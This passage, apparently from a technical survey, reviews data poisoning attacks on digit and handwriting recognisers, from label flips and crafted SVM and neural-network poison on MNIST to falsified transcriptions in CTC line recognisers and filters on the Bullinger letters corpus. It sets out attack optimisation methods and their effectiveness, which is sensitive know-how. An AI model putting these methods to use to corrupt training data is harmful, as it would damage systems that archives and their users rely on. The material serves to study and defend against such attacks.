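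One of their ten datasets was UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gisette* (2008), a set of handwritten fours and nines with some extra features computed from the pixels. The table gives the share of training labels they had to flip before the SVM misread half of 800 test images, which is no better than guessing.

| Training images | RBF kernel, ALFA | RBF kernel, random | Linear kernel, ALFA | Linear kernel, random |
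|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.1% | 29.4% | 43.6% | 47.7% |
| 200 | 17.8% | 38.7% | 37.9% | 47.0% |
| 300 | 19.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% | 47.6% |

With an RBF kernel, choosing which labels to flip cut the number of flips needed for a 50% error rate by about half. The advantage was smaller with a linear kernel, and flipping the labels of the digits furthest from the boundary did as well as ALFA on 200 and 300 images. Flipping the labels of the digits closest to the boundary was the worst strategy. With the RBF kernel, it took about 70% of the labels, presumably because such flips mainly affect ambiguous digits, and the SVM must also misclassify clear ones to reach 50%.

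The label flips that do the most damage overall tend to be on clear digits, where a person checking the corpus would notice them most easily. Flips on a closed 4 are easier to miss, but they have little effect beyond how the classifier reads similar fours and nines.

In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues added further search methods and tested them on five datasets, none of them handwriting, in experiments from about 2014. With 20% of the labels flipped, their methods raised the error to nearly 50%, while random flips hardly raised it to 30%. The attacker knew the learning algorithm and all the training data, and each experiment used only two classes and at most 500 training samples. In the gisette results, the share of labels that had to be flipped with an RBF kernel rose with the size of the training set, so the same damage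 to a corpus as large as MNIST may well require flipping a larger share. *BadLabel* (2023) later extended chosen flips to deep networks with many classes.

### Measurements from 2026

For ordinary label flips on digits, recent figures mostly agree with the older ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped 5% to 20% of the labels in MNIST and in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy. On MNIST it lost 0.55 points with 5% of labels flipped but 0.35 with 10%, so differences this small probably reflect chance. Two linear classifiers lost more, one of them up to 6.6 points. These figures don't show how a current neural network would respond.

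*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports a much stronger effect in a classifier of vehicle recordings. The experimenters relabelled 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training set, and the classifier then took 95.7% of test trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, which implies that the 48 flips covered only about a sixth of them, well short of a majority. Four times as many flips gave the same success rate. The majority argument explains neither result. The rarity of trucks may have played a part, so the results are not grounds for expecting 0.5% to do the same to the fours in MNIST, where all ten digits are about equally common.

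The paper's explanation for the unchanged accuracy carries over to digits more easily. If an attack affects only one class, which makes up a share β of the test samples, overall accuracy can fall by at most β. Misreading every 4 would lower an MNIST classifier's accuracy by about ten points, which anyone would notice. Misreading only a style that accounts for a tenth of the fours would lower it by about one point. That drop would still be visible on MNIST, but on a harder task it could be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs.

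Changing labels alone can plant a backdoor that responds to an added mark. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examined one such attack, FLIP, on photographs. FLIP scores possible label flips across the whole training set and does not direct them to any one class. Yet when the goal was to have trucks classified as deer, 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels were on truck images. A curator who rechecked only the truck images would have missed the other 203.

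## Crafted images that lower a character classifier's accuracy

Random label flips do little harm to a neural network because they pull its weights in many directions. An attacker who can also alter the images can try to make every false sample pull the weights in the same direction. Gradient-based attacks start from a genuine digit and adjust its pixels so that training on it lowers the classifier's accuracy as much as possible. In 2012, one such image raised the error of a classifier trained on 100 digits from at most 5% to at least 15%. The same kind of attack is much less effective on the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images, although newer methods have recovered some of that effectiveness.

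### A training run inside the attacker's problem

To design the poison, an attacker has to predict what training will do with it. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write this as two nested problems:

choose *P* from Φ to maximise *L*(*V*, *ŵ*),

where *ŵ* is the *w* that minimises *J*(*D* ∪ *P*, *w*)

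- *D* is the clean training set and *P* the set of poison samples, so *D* ∪ *P* is everything the victim trains on.
- Φ contains every set of poison samples that the attacker could submit. It may limit their number, fix their labels and keep each pixel between black and white.
- *w* stands for any setting of the classifier's weights, and *J* for the training loss.
- *ŵ* is the setting that training arrives at.
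- *V* is a set of correctly labelled digits that the attacker keeps aside, and *L* is the loss on them. They stand in for the digits that the victim will later want to read.

The inner problem, finding *ŵ*, is ordinary training. The outer one is harder because the poison is not part of *V* and can raise *L* only by changing *ŵ*. For a single pixel *x* of a poison image, the chain rule gives

d*L*/d*x* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (∂*L*/∂*ŵ*<sub>*j*</sub>) × (∂*ŵ*<sub>*j*</sub>/∂*x*)

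where the sum runs over all the weights. The factor ∂*L*/∂*ŵ*<sub>*j*</sub> is how much the validation loss changes with one weight, which any training program can compute. The factor ∂*ŵ*<sub>*j*</sub>/∂*x* is how much the finished weight would have changed if the pixel had been slightly brighter.

In a toy model whose only weight is the average of 100 training values, raising one value by 1 raises the weight by 0.01. A classifier has no such simple formula for how changing one pixel of a training image affects its weights. Measuring the effect directly would take a separate training run for each of the 784 pixels, and the attacker would have to repeat all of them after every small change to the image. Much of the research on these attacks has looked for ways to calculate this effect with less computation.

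### One crafted digit against a support vector machine

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found such a way for the SVM. With a linear kernel, an SVM gives an image *x* the score *w*·*x* + *b*, where *b* is a constant, and chooses between two digits by the sign of the score. Its weights are a sum of training images:

*w* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> α<sub>*i*</sub> *y*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub>

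Here *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is +1 for one digit and −1 for the other, and α<sub>*i*</sub> is the influence of image *i*, which ranges from zero to a fixed cap. The margin is a strip around the SVM's boundary that training is designed to keep clear of images. Images outside the margin on their own side have no influence, those exactly on its edge have some, and those inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary have the maximum.

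For a classifier that separates sevens from ones, the attack works as follows:

1. Train the SVM on the clean digits.
2. Copy a random 7 and label the copy 1.
3. Add the copy to the training set and update the SVM.
4. Compute how the validation loss would change with each of the copy's 784 pixels.
5. Move the copy a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and return to step 3. Stop when the loss barely changes.

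The validation loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y* × score), summed over the validation digits. A digit's loss is zero when it is well on the correct side of the decision boundary, and grows linearly as it moves towards the wrong side.

Step 4 relies on SVM training having an exact solution. After a tiny change to the copy, the images on the margin must still lie on it, and the total influence of the two classes must still balance. These conditions form linear equations, and solving them gives the change in *b* and every α<sub>*i*</sub>. The equations hold only while no image enters or leaves the margin, so the steps must be small.

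The gradient is also proportional to the copy's own influence. If the copy moves safely onto the side that matches its false label, its influence drops to zero and the search stalls, so a copy that starts too close to that side may be useless.

Following a gradient can lead to a poor local maximum, so Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on artificial data with two features, where they could train an SVM with the poison at every position in the plane and map the resulting error. The search ended at good local maxima. With a linear kernel, the loss kept growing as the poison moved further away, and the search stopped only at the edge of the permitted area, so the attacker's limits in Φ affect how much damage is possible.

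One attack on MNIST targeted three linear classifiers, trained to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0 respectively. Each classifier had 100 training digits, and the attacker used 500 validation digits. The attack started with images of a 7 labelled 1, a 9 labelled 8 and a 4 labelled 0. As it progressed, each image looked somewhat more like the digit in its false label. The bottom of the 7 straightened, the lower part of the 9 became rounder, and rounded noise appeared around the edge of the 4.

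In the runs Biggio and colleagues show, a single crafted image among 101, a poisoning rate of about 1%, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The 2–5% error was measured with the mislabelled copy already in the training set and its pixels unchanged, so nearly all of the damage came from the crafted pixels rather than the random label flip. When they added more crafted images and averaged over several random choices of training digits, the error rose steadily with the poisoning rate, though it varied a lot between runs.

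The attacker in these experiments knew the learning algorithm and all the training data, and could choose the label. Biggio and colleagues regard the need to control the label as an important practical limitation. If a trusted person labels every incoming image, the attacker can't count on a 7 getting the label 1. Handwriting is otherwise a convenient target, because the attacker can submit the computed pixels directly as an image. Someone attacking a spam filter would still have to write an email with the computed features.

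The small training set probably helped the attack too. A hundred images span at most 100 of the 784 dimensions of pixel space, and a clean SVM has no weight outside that span because its weights are a sum of training images. A crafted image can add weight outside the span. This doesn't change the scores of the clean training digits, so training on them doesn't counteract it, but it can change the scores of test digits that have ink in other places.

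### Differentiating through a shortened training run

The same approach works for other learners whose training loss is convex, meaning that it has no local minima apart from the best one. At the end of training, the gradient of *J* with respect to the weights is zero, and it has to stay zero when the poison changes slightly. This condition gives

∂*ŵ*/∂*x* = −*H*<sup>−1</sup> × ∂(∇*J*)/∂*x*

where ∇*J* is the gradient and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *J* for every pair of weights. With *p* weights, *H* has *p*² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to *p*³.

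A logistic regression classifier computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each of the ten digits and turns the sums into probabilities. On MNIST it has 7,850 weights, so the matrix *H* has about 62 million entries. For a convolutional network with 450,000 weights, *H* would have about 200 billion entries and take up some 800 gigabytes. Some methods avoid storing *H*, but the formula still assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, and neural network training usually stops before that.

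Muñoz-González and colleagues trained the model for a fixed number of ordinary updates, *T*, instead of to completion, and differentiated through those updates. Each update depends slightly on the poison image because the image contributes to the gradient. To find a pixel's total effect on the validation loss, they worked backwards from the final weights. At each step, they added the pixel's direct effect on the loss through that update, then calculated how the loss depended on the weights one step earlier.

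This requires the weights from every step, and storing them could take a lot of memory in a long run. The method instead recovers them by undoing the updates one at a time, which is why it is called back-gradient optimisation. It can use far fewer updates than a full training run. For logistic regression on MNIST, it used 60.

Muñoz-González and colleagues trained this logistic regression on 1,000 digits from all ten classes, and used another 1,000 for the attacker's validation set and 8,000 for testing. Adding up to 60 crafted images (just under 6% of the enlarged training set) almost doubled the error, averaged over ten random splits of the data. Adding the same number of randomly mislabelled digits raised the error much less. The attack affected all ten digits to a similar degree, though 5 was among the easier ones to attack.

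A variation of the method can cause a specific kind of error. The attacker relabels the validation digits with the answers they want, then minimises the loss on them. To make the classifier read eights as threes, the researchers used a validation set of eights labelled 3. With 40 crafted images among 1,000 clean ones, the error on eights rose from about 20% to about 50%, and most of the misread eights were read as threes. The error on threes also rose slightly.

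### The first attempt on a convolutional network

The same paper includes a small trial on the convolutional network with 450,000 weights, using only the digits 1, 5 and 6, with 1,000 training images and 10 crafted ones. The network's error did not rise significantly. Under the same conditions, crafted images raised the error of a logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) later described the attack on neural networks as ineffective because it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

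Ten images are too few to show that networks resist crafted poison in general. In the same paper, a small network with ten hidden units learned to filter spam from only 100 emails, and its error rose to as much as 25% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, compared with 30% for two linear classifiers.

The digits crafted against the convolutional network looked the same as the originals, while those crafted against the logistic regression were visibly altered. Both kinds had false labels, so anyone comparing image and label could have noticed them. The poison did not transfer between the two models. Digits crafted against the logistic regression had no effect on the network, and those crafted against the network harmed the logistic regression no more than random label flips did.

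### Poisoning all of MNIST

With 1,000 training digits, a 6% attack needs about 60 images, which back-gradient optimisation can craft one after another. With the full training set, even a 3% attack needs well over a thousand, so Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, trained a second network to produce them. This network takes a genuine digit and its label and outputs an altered image. The label stays the same, which makes this a clean-label attack.

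The researchers first trained this generator to reproduce its input, so that its images would look like real digits. They then alternated between one update to the generator, which raised the validation loss, and 20 updates to the classifier on both clean and poisoned data. This method, called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), accounts for how the classifier's weights would respond to each generator update. Its running time does not increase with the number of poison images. To measure the damage, they trained a new classifier from scratch on the clean and poisoned digits.

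The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with 3 poison images for every 100 clean ones. The "small network" has three layers, and the convolutional network has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network | Hours to attack the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips, images unchanged | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
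| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 |

Back-gradient optimisation took about 90 days to lower the convolutional network's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. TGDA lowered it about twelve times as much in three days. Most of TGDA's advantage on networks depended on predicting how the classifier would respond. When Lu and colleagues left out the classifier's updates during the attack, the small network's accuracy fell by only 0.02 points. When they skipped the initial training of the generator, the convolutional network's accuracy fell by 0.41 points instead of 1.11, and the images no longer looked like ordinary digits.

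The convolutional network's accuracy fell by only 1.11 points, but its error rate more than doubled, from 0.87% to 1.98%, or from 87 to 198 misread digits out of 10,000. The small network's error rate rose by about three quarters and the logistic regression's by about a third, so the most accurate classifier had the largest relative increase in error. Most of the research reports the drop in accuracy, but the relative increase in error would matter to an archive that plans for a certain number of corrections.

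TGDA's poisoned images also transferred between models better than the 2017 poisoned digits. Images crafted against the convolutional network lowered the small network's accuracy by 1.47 points and the logistic regression's by 3.22, the latter slightly more than images crafted against the logistic regression itself. Images crafted against the logistic regression lowered the two networks' accuracy by less than 0.3 points. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim will train would therefore do better to craft images against a convolutional network.

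Lu and colleagues also varied the size of the training set, using only ones and sevens and keeping the poison at 3%. Both the 2012 attack on SVMs and back-gradient optimisation became less effective as the set grew. The number of poison images grew in proportion, so dilution cannot explain this. A larger set of clean digits may cover more of the ways a digit can vary, leaving fewer ways for the poison to change the classifier without clean digits counteracting it. If so, results from 100 or 1,000 digits overstate the danger to a full-sized corpus.

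### Aiming for particular weights

TGDA's modest results could mean that digit classifiers are hard to damage, or that the attack was still weak. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this by comparing TGDA with a method that changes a classifier's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. Changing the convolutional network's weights by half their size lowered its accuracy by 24.78 points. TGDA changed them by 74% of their size but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. Harmful weights therefore exist within that distance, but training on TGDA's poison did not reach them.

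Their new attack, Gradient Canceling, starts from a set of harmful weights, *w*\*, found by the overwriting method, and looks for poison that would make training settle there. Training can settle only where the gradients of all the samples balance. If there are ε poison images for every clean one, this requires

*g*<sub>clean</sub>(*w*\*) + ε × *g*<sub>poison</sub>(*w*\*) = 0

where each *g* is the average gradient of the loss at *w*\*. Since *w*\* is fixed, the attacker can adjust the poison images to bring the sum close to zero without retraining the classifier at every step. The attack is a refinement of an earlier one on convex learners.

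The equation also implies a limit on each poison image's influence, which is easiest to see in a logistic regression with two classes. At harmful weights *w*\*, the clean images usually pull towards smaller weights, so the poison has to pull towards larger ones. The strength of this pull is the gradient's component along *w*\* multiplied by the length of *w*\*, and it cannot exceed about 0.28 for any poison image, whatever its pixels. The pull is strongest when the classifier gives the image's label a probability of about 78%. It is close to zero when the classifier is nearly certain of the label, and an image that the classifier misclassifies pulls towards smaller weights. If the clean images pull towards smaller weights with an average strength of 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poison image for every two clean ones.

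For the convolutional network and the weights that lowered its accuracy by 24.78 points, the two-class formula gives a threshold of 0.98, meaning almost as many poison images as clean ones. For ten classes, the proof supports only a threshold about a quarter as high, but Lu and colleagues found that the two-class formula predicted their results better.

An attacker can do considerable harm below the threshold, because training may end up close to *w*\* without reaching it. The next table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points, when the poison images are clipped to the range of the clean data. Figures in brackets are for unclipped images.

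| Poison images per 100 clean ones | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.28 (22.79) | 3.25 (6.10) | 5.87 (9.55) |
| 10 | 26.77 (63.83) | 5.10 (9.77) | 12.50 (20.10) |
| 100 | 28.99 (67.01) | 6.53 (12.05) | 13.32 (23.80) |

The figures for clipped poison are the relevant ones for a handwriting corpus, because an ordinary greyscale file cannot store a pixel darker than black or brighter than white. An attacker who submits images could not use the unclipped poison. Clipping also makes the poison harder for outlier filters to remove.

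Even with clipping, three poison images per 100 clean ones raised the convolutional network's error from 0.87% to 6.74%, more than five times the increase that TGDA caused. Much of the resistance that networks showed in earlier experiments was therefore due to weak attacks. Convolutional networks also no longer look like the safest choice, since this one lost more accuracy than the small network. Going from 10 to 100 poison images per 100 clean ones did little further damage, probably because the attack steered training toward a fixed set of weights and could hardly do more damage than those weights would.

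The attacker in these experiments knows the network's design and has the clean training data. The paper's main MNIST results do not show how much of the damage would remain if the attacker guessed the design or training settings wrong.

### Why some data resist poisoning

Even strong attacks do little damage on some datasets. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four of the best attacks on linear SVMs, again with poison amounting to 3% of the clean data. The four attacks usually did about the same damage on any one dataset, but the results varied widely between datasets. Error rose by less than 4 percentage points for MNIST's ones and sevens and for its sixes and nines, by about 9 points on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, and by more than 30 points on the Enron email corpus.

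The result for ones and sevens differs sharply from the 2012 result, in which a single image raised the error of the same kind of classifier on the same two digits by at least 10 points. The full set of ones and sevens has about 13,000 training images, so 3% is roughly 390 poison images. The attacks and the selection of runs also differ, but much of the contrast is probably because the 2012 classifier was trained on only 100 digits.

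Suya and colleagues prove, for data in which each class follows a bell curve, that linear classifiers resist even the best possible attack when the classes are far apart, the samples of each class lie close together, and the attacker can only add poison within a small range. For real data, the relevant separation, spread and range are those measured along the direction in which the classifier separates the classes.

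Suppose two equally common classes have their centres at −5 and +5 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the poison moves the boundary from 0 to 2. The nearer centre is still three standard deviations from the boundary, so the overall error stays below 0.1%. If the centres are at −2 and +2 instead, the same shift puts the boundary at the centre of one class, and the error rises from about 2% to 25%. How far the poison can move the boundary depends partly on how extreme the poisoned values can be, which the fixed range of pixel values limits for images.

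A curator can't judge a classifier's vulnerability to poisoning from its accuracy on clean data alone. Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, which made the remaining ones easier to classify, but poisoning still raised the error by more than 30 points.

On this reasoning, pairs of characters with similar shapes should be easier to poison. Suya and colleagues chose fours and nines as an example of a relatively vulnerable pair. The 62-class version of EMNIST has pairs, such as C and c, that are much more alike than any in MNIST. It might therefore be considerably easier to attack, although this is an extrapolation from linear classifiers with two classes.

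The neural network results also suggest that the losses on MNIST are small in large part because its digits are easy to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, TGDA lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 4.29 points and that of the much larger ResNet-18 by 5.54 points, with the same 3% of poison. Both lost more than any of the MNIST classifiers. ResNet-18 lost the most, so a larger network is not protection in itself.

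### Lowering accuracy through the order of training

Some recent work on MNIST does not use images crafted to lower general accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares label flips with backdoors. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tests whether an attacker can do damage with genuine digits and correct labels by choosing which of them the network is trained on first.

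The order matters because each update starts from the weights the previous one left. In the experiment, the attacker chose a short sequence of digits for the start of training. By the fourth epoch, all four versions of the attack had left the network less accurate than normal training did. The network still kept learning, and finished with higher accuracy than it had after its first epoch. The paper calls the effect modest.

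Comparing images with labels would not reveal anything wrong with such a corpus. But the attacker must control the order in which the training program reads the samples, and someone who only contributes data normally can't. Most training programs shuffle the corpus before every epoch, which would undo any order stored in the file.

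## What altered transcriptions do to a line recogniser

A transcription can have a wrong letter, lack a word, contain a word that nobody wrote, or belong to a different line, whereas a false label on a digit can only name another class. The kind of error matters because a CTC recogniser also uses the transcription to match strokes to characters during training. In one test on English handwriting, deleting 30% of the characters from the transcriptions at random about doubled the error rate, and deleting half of them raised it tenfold. Far fewer errors may do harm if they follow a pattern, but nobody seems to have tested this by deliberately falsifying handwriting transcriptions.

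### The CTC loss and its gradient

Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, introduced the CTC loss. Let *P*<sub>*t*</sub>(*k*) be the probability that the network gives to symbol *k*, a character or the blank, in column *t* of an image with *T* columns. The loss for a stored transcription is

*L* = −log Σ<sub>π</sub> *P*<sub>1</sub>(π<sub>1</sub>) × *P*<sub>2</sub>(π<sub>2</sub>) × … × *P*<sub>*T*</sub>(π<sub>*T*</sub>)

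The sum runs over every alignment π that yields the transcription. Multiplying the columns' probabilities assumes that the symbols in different columns are independent of one another, given the image.

In each column, the network first computes a score for every symbol and then turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of symbol *k* in column *t* is

*P*<sub>*t*</sub>(*k*) − *s*<sub>*t*</sub>(*k*)

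where *s*<sub>*t*</sub>(*k*) is the share of the valid alignments that have *k* in column *t*, with each alignment weighted by its probability. Training moves scores against the gradient, so a negative value raises the score. In other words, the network compares what it predicted in a column with what the transcription implies for that column, given the network's own current idea of where the characters are.

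Suppose an image has two columns, and in each column the network gives a probability of 0.6 to "a", 0.3 to "b" and 0.1 to the blank (-). The text "a" can come from three alignments, "aa" (0.36), "a-" (0.06) and "-a" (0.06), so its total probability is 0.48. The corresponding sum for "b" is 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.15.

If the stored transcription is "a", no valid alignment has a b in the first column, so the gradient for b there is 0.3 − 0 = +0.3, and training makes b less likely. If someone changes the transcription to "b", the alignments with b in the first column make up 0.12 of the total of 0.15, or 0.8. The gradient becomes 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and training makes b more likely. The table adds two other false labels for the same image, which is assumed to show an a.

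| Stored transcription | Its probability | First-column gradient for a | For b | For the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" (correct) | 0.48 | −0.275 | +0.3 | −0.025 |
| "b" (substitution) | 0.15 | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| empty (deletion) | 0.01 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| "ab" (insertion) | 0.18 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Deleting a character from a transcription trains the network to output a blank where there is ink. Inserting one trains it to read part of a real character as the extra one. For example, if a two-column image of "a" is labelled "ab", the only valid alignment puts "a" in the first column, which is correct, and "b" in the second. The gradient for "b" in the second column is −0.7, so training raises the score of "b" on half of the a's strokes.

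As with digits, a false label produces a larger gradient when the network is more confident in the correct label. If the network assigns a probability of 0.98 to "a" in both columns and 0.01 to each of the other symbols, the first-column gradient for "a" is −0.01 with the correct label and +0.98 with the false label "b".

### From one wrong letter to the wrong line

If someone changes the transcription "paid 70 pounds" to "paid 10 pounds", a recogniser that reads fairly well still aligns the other thirteen characters with their own strokes. Nearly all the probability falls on alignments that do this, so only the image columns containing the 7 receive a seriously wrong gradient. The effect is much like flipping the label on one character image.

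Removing "70" altogether leaves its ink without matching characters in the transcription. The surrounding words can stay in place, so the easiest solution is for the recogniser to treat the number as blank. An added word has no matching ink, so it has to be aligned with columns that belong to neighbouring words. If the transcription has more characters than the image has columns, no alignment is valid, the loss is infinite, and the training program has to skip the line.

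When a line image is paired with the text of another line, hardly any character matches the strokes under it. Wrong gradients then reach most of the image, and the line doesn't help the network find the right alignment. If software matches lines to a page's transcription by counting, one missing line near the top can create many such pairs, because it shifts the text of every line below it.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured a similar effect in speech recognition in *Learning from Flawed Data*. They cut audiobooks and their texts into equal pieces without checking that the cuts matched, so each piece of audio was paired with text that partly belonged to its neighbour. In one chapter, the resulting text error per piece ranged from about 20% to 80%. A CTC recogniser trained on 100 hours of this material got 98.8% of the words wrong on a clean test set, compared with 5.2% when trained on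 carefully aligned recordings of the same books. With nearly ten times as much misaligned audio, the error rate was 99.6%.

In that experiment the misalignment affected the whole corpus. A few mispaired lines among thousands of good ones would have far less effect, because the network could still learn from the good lines where characters are. Among the Arabic-script corpora that Al-azzawi and colleagues cleaned, retraining noticeably improved results only for the one with 8.5% faulty training lines, many of which were badly cut or rotated.

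### Random errors in handwriting and speech

Pratap, Hannun and colleagues (2022), in *Star Temporal Classification*, come closest to a controlled test on handwriting. To find out whether a recogniser could learn from cheap, incomplete transcriptions, they deleted characters at random from the transcriptions of IAM's training lines. They then trained a convolutional network with CTC and with their own loss, STC, which allows for missing characters. The table gives the CER on the unaltered test lines.

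| Characters deleted from training | CTC | STC |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.4% | – |
| 10% | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| 30% | 11.6% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 13.5% |
| 70% | 78.5% | 26.7% |

The jump between 30% and 50% is consistent with the majority argument. Evenly spread substitutions divide the false labels among many characters, whereas every deletion produces the same false label, the blank. Once half the characters are missing, a given letter is labelled as blank as often as it is labelled correctly. A recogniser that omitted characters at the same rate as its training transcriptions would have a CER of about 50% at that point and about 70% in the last row, not far from the measured values. The CER alone can't confirm that the extra errors were omissions.

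Deleting whole words from speech transcriptions did more damage. In the same study, CTC's word error rate (the CER's equivalent for words) was 48.2% with 40% of the words missing and 100% with 70% missing. Random deletion is still an inefficient attack. Removing a tenth of all characters raised the handwriting recogniser's CER by only 2.3 points, and anyone who opened the file would see many gaps in the text.

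The figures for substitutions and insertions again come from speech recognition. In *Bypass Temporal Classification*, Gao, Wiesner and colleagues (2023) altered the transcriptions of 100 hours of read English and trained with CTC. They measured the word error rate with and without a language model, a separate program that estimates how likely a sequence of words is.

| Share of the text affected | Substitutions, with language model | Substitutions, without | Insertions, with language model | Insertions, without |
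|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 15.4% | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| 30% | 12.9% | 20.4% | 19.5% | 29.3% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 43.2% | failed | failed |
| 70% | failed | failed | failed | failed |

"Failed" means that training did not converge. With correct transcriptions and the language model, the word error rate was 5.6%. Insertions look worse than substitutions here, but the order was reversed on TIMIT, a much smaller speech corpus. Substituting half of the speech sounds in TIMIT's transcriptions gave an error rate of 49.2%, while inserting the same number of false ones gave 28.8%. These results are a poor basis for predicting which type of error a handwriting recogniser tolerates better.

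Results on both corpora suggest that sequences are more fragile than single characters. With 70% of TIMIT's sounds replaced at random, the correct label is still far more common than any one wrong label, and a digit classifier could cope with that. But the speech recogniser's error rate rose from 13.5% to 63.1%. This is probably partly because the recogniser has to find the alignment from mostly false text, though memorisation may also contribute, since TIMIT has only 3,696 training sentences.

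STC and its relatives avoid the problem by using a wildcard, a symbol that can stand for any character or word. In the version from *Learning from Flawed Data*, the wildcard can replace a stored word that doesn't fit the signal, or fill a gap where the transcription has nothing. Each use carries a penalty. Without it, the network could reduce its loss by matching everything to wildcards, so the penalty starts high and falls during training. This version lowered the error rate on the badly cut audiobooks from 98.8% to 7.9%. *A Training Criterion with Token-Level Tolerance to Transcription Ambiguity* (2026) points out that the wildcard in that version spans whole words, and develops one for smaller units.

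Wildcards should help most against scattered false transcriptions, which contradict what the network has learned from the rest of the corpus. They offer less protection against a false reading that is repeated consistently. While the penalty for using a wildcard is high, training mostly follows the transcriptions as written, and the network may learn the false reading. By the time the penalty has fallen, that reading fits the image well and no longer needs a wildcard.

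### Recognisers that have learned language

CTC itself treats the columns separately, although the layers beneath it can look at neighbouring strokes. An encoder-decoder network makes each character depend on the preceding text as well:

*P*(text | image) = *P*(*y*<sub>1</sub> | image) × *P*(*y*<sub>2</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>, image) × *P*(*y*<sub>3</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>, image) × …

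This changes the effect of a mispaired line. The text doesn't match the image, but it is still ordinary language, so the decoder can lower its loss by learning which letters and words tend to follow one another and relying less on the strokes. Enough such lines would probably produce a recogniser that writes fluent text with little connection to the page. An omitted word also has a different effect, because the decoder has no columns to fill with blanks and instead learns to go straight from the word before the omission to the word after it.

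Teacher forcing, which feeds the stored text back to the network, can also interfere with alignment. *RNN-Transducer-based Losses for Speech Recognition on Noisy Targets* (Bataev, 2025) discusses this problem in the RNN-Transducer, a speech recogniser that sums over alignments as CTC does but also takes the preceding text as input. A false word in that input can keep the network from learning the correct alignment. Bataev says that making this design robust to faulty transcriptions is an unsolved problem, and that remedies for CTC cannot simply be carried over.

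A language model can also sit outside the recogniser. The program then looks for the text with the highest value of

log *P*(text | image) + α × log *P*<sub>LM</sub>(text) + β × length

where *P*<sub>LM</sub> is the language model's probability, and α and β are weights chosen on validation data. The last term keeps the search from favouring short texts.

Decoding with a language model repairs errors that produce unlikely text. *From Weak Labels to Strong Results* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which a speech recogniser learned only from transcriptions full of misspellings and similar-sounding words. It turned "Everybody talks about happiness these days" into "e bod tal abou hapne thel da". Further training on ten minutes of accurate transcriptions gave "Ever body talks about hapines thees das", and adding a language model left one wrong word out of six. In the speech table above, the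 language model more than halved the error rate at 10% substitutions, but at 50% it lowered the rate only from 43.2% to 36.1%.

A language model gives no such protection when the false text is as plausible as the true one, and it can even cause the error. Suppose the recogniser gives "70" a probability of 0.8 and "10" a probability of 0.2, but the language model gives "10" ten times the probability of "70" in this kind of document. With α = 1, the scores for "70" and "10" are in the ratio 0.8 to 2, and the program outputs "10". With α = 0.5, the ratio is 0.8 to about 0.63, and it outputs "70". An attacker could therefore cause errors by tampering with the text that the language model learns from, without changing any line image or transcription.

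### The Bullinger letters

For real handwriting, the effect of systematic transcription errors is best documented in the correspondence of Heinrich Bullinger, a 16th-century Swiss church reformer. Scholars had transcribed many of the letters page by page, and a program, Transkribus, matched their text to images of individual lines. This produced 109,627 training lines, mostly in Latin and early German. When a writer had split a word across two lines, the program usually assigned the whole word to one of them. Other errors involved punctuation, capitals and abbreviations, which the scholars had written out in full.

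Jungo, Wegmann and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Ground Truth Quality on Handwriting Recognition*, trained two recognisers on this corpus: PyLaia, a convolutional and recurrent network with a CTC loss, and TrOCR, whose decoder is a language model trained beforehand on other text. They then tried three ways of removing suspect training lines:

- The hyphenation filter dropped every line that might contain a split word. It looked for lines where a recogniser's output and the stored text differed by at least three added or missing characters at the relevant edge, and also used a separate model trained to spot split words in Finnish court records. It left 80,494 lines, or 73.4%.
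- The length filter compared the number of characters in a recogniser's output with the number in the stored text, and kept the lines whose difference lay within one standard deviation of the mean. It left 89,285 lines, or 81.4%.
- The early length filter did the same with a recogniser that had trained for only 10 epochs instead of up to 100, in case the longer training had already taught it the errors. It left 81.8%.

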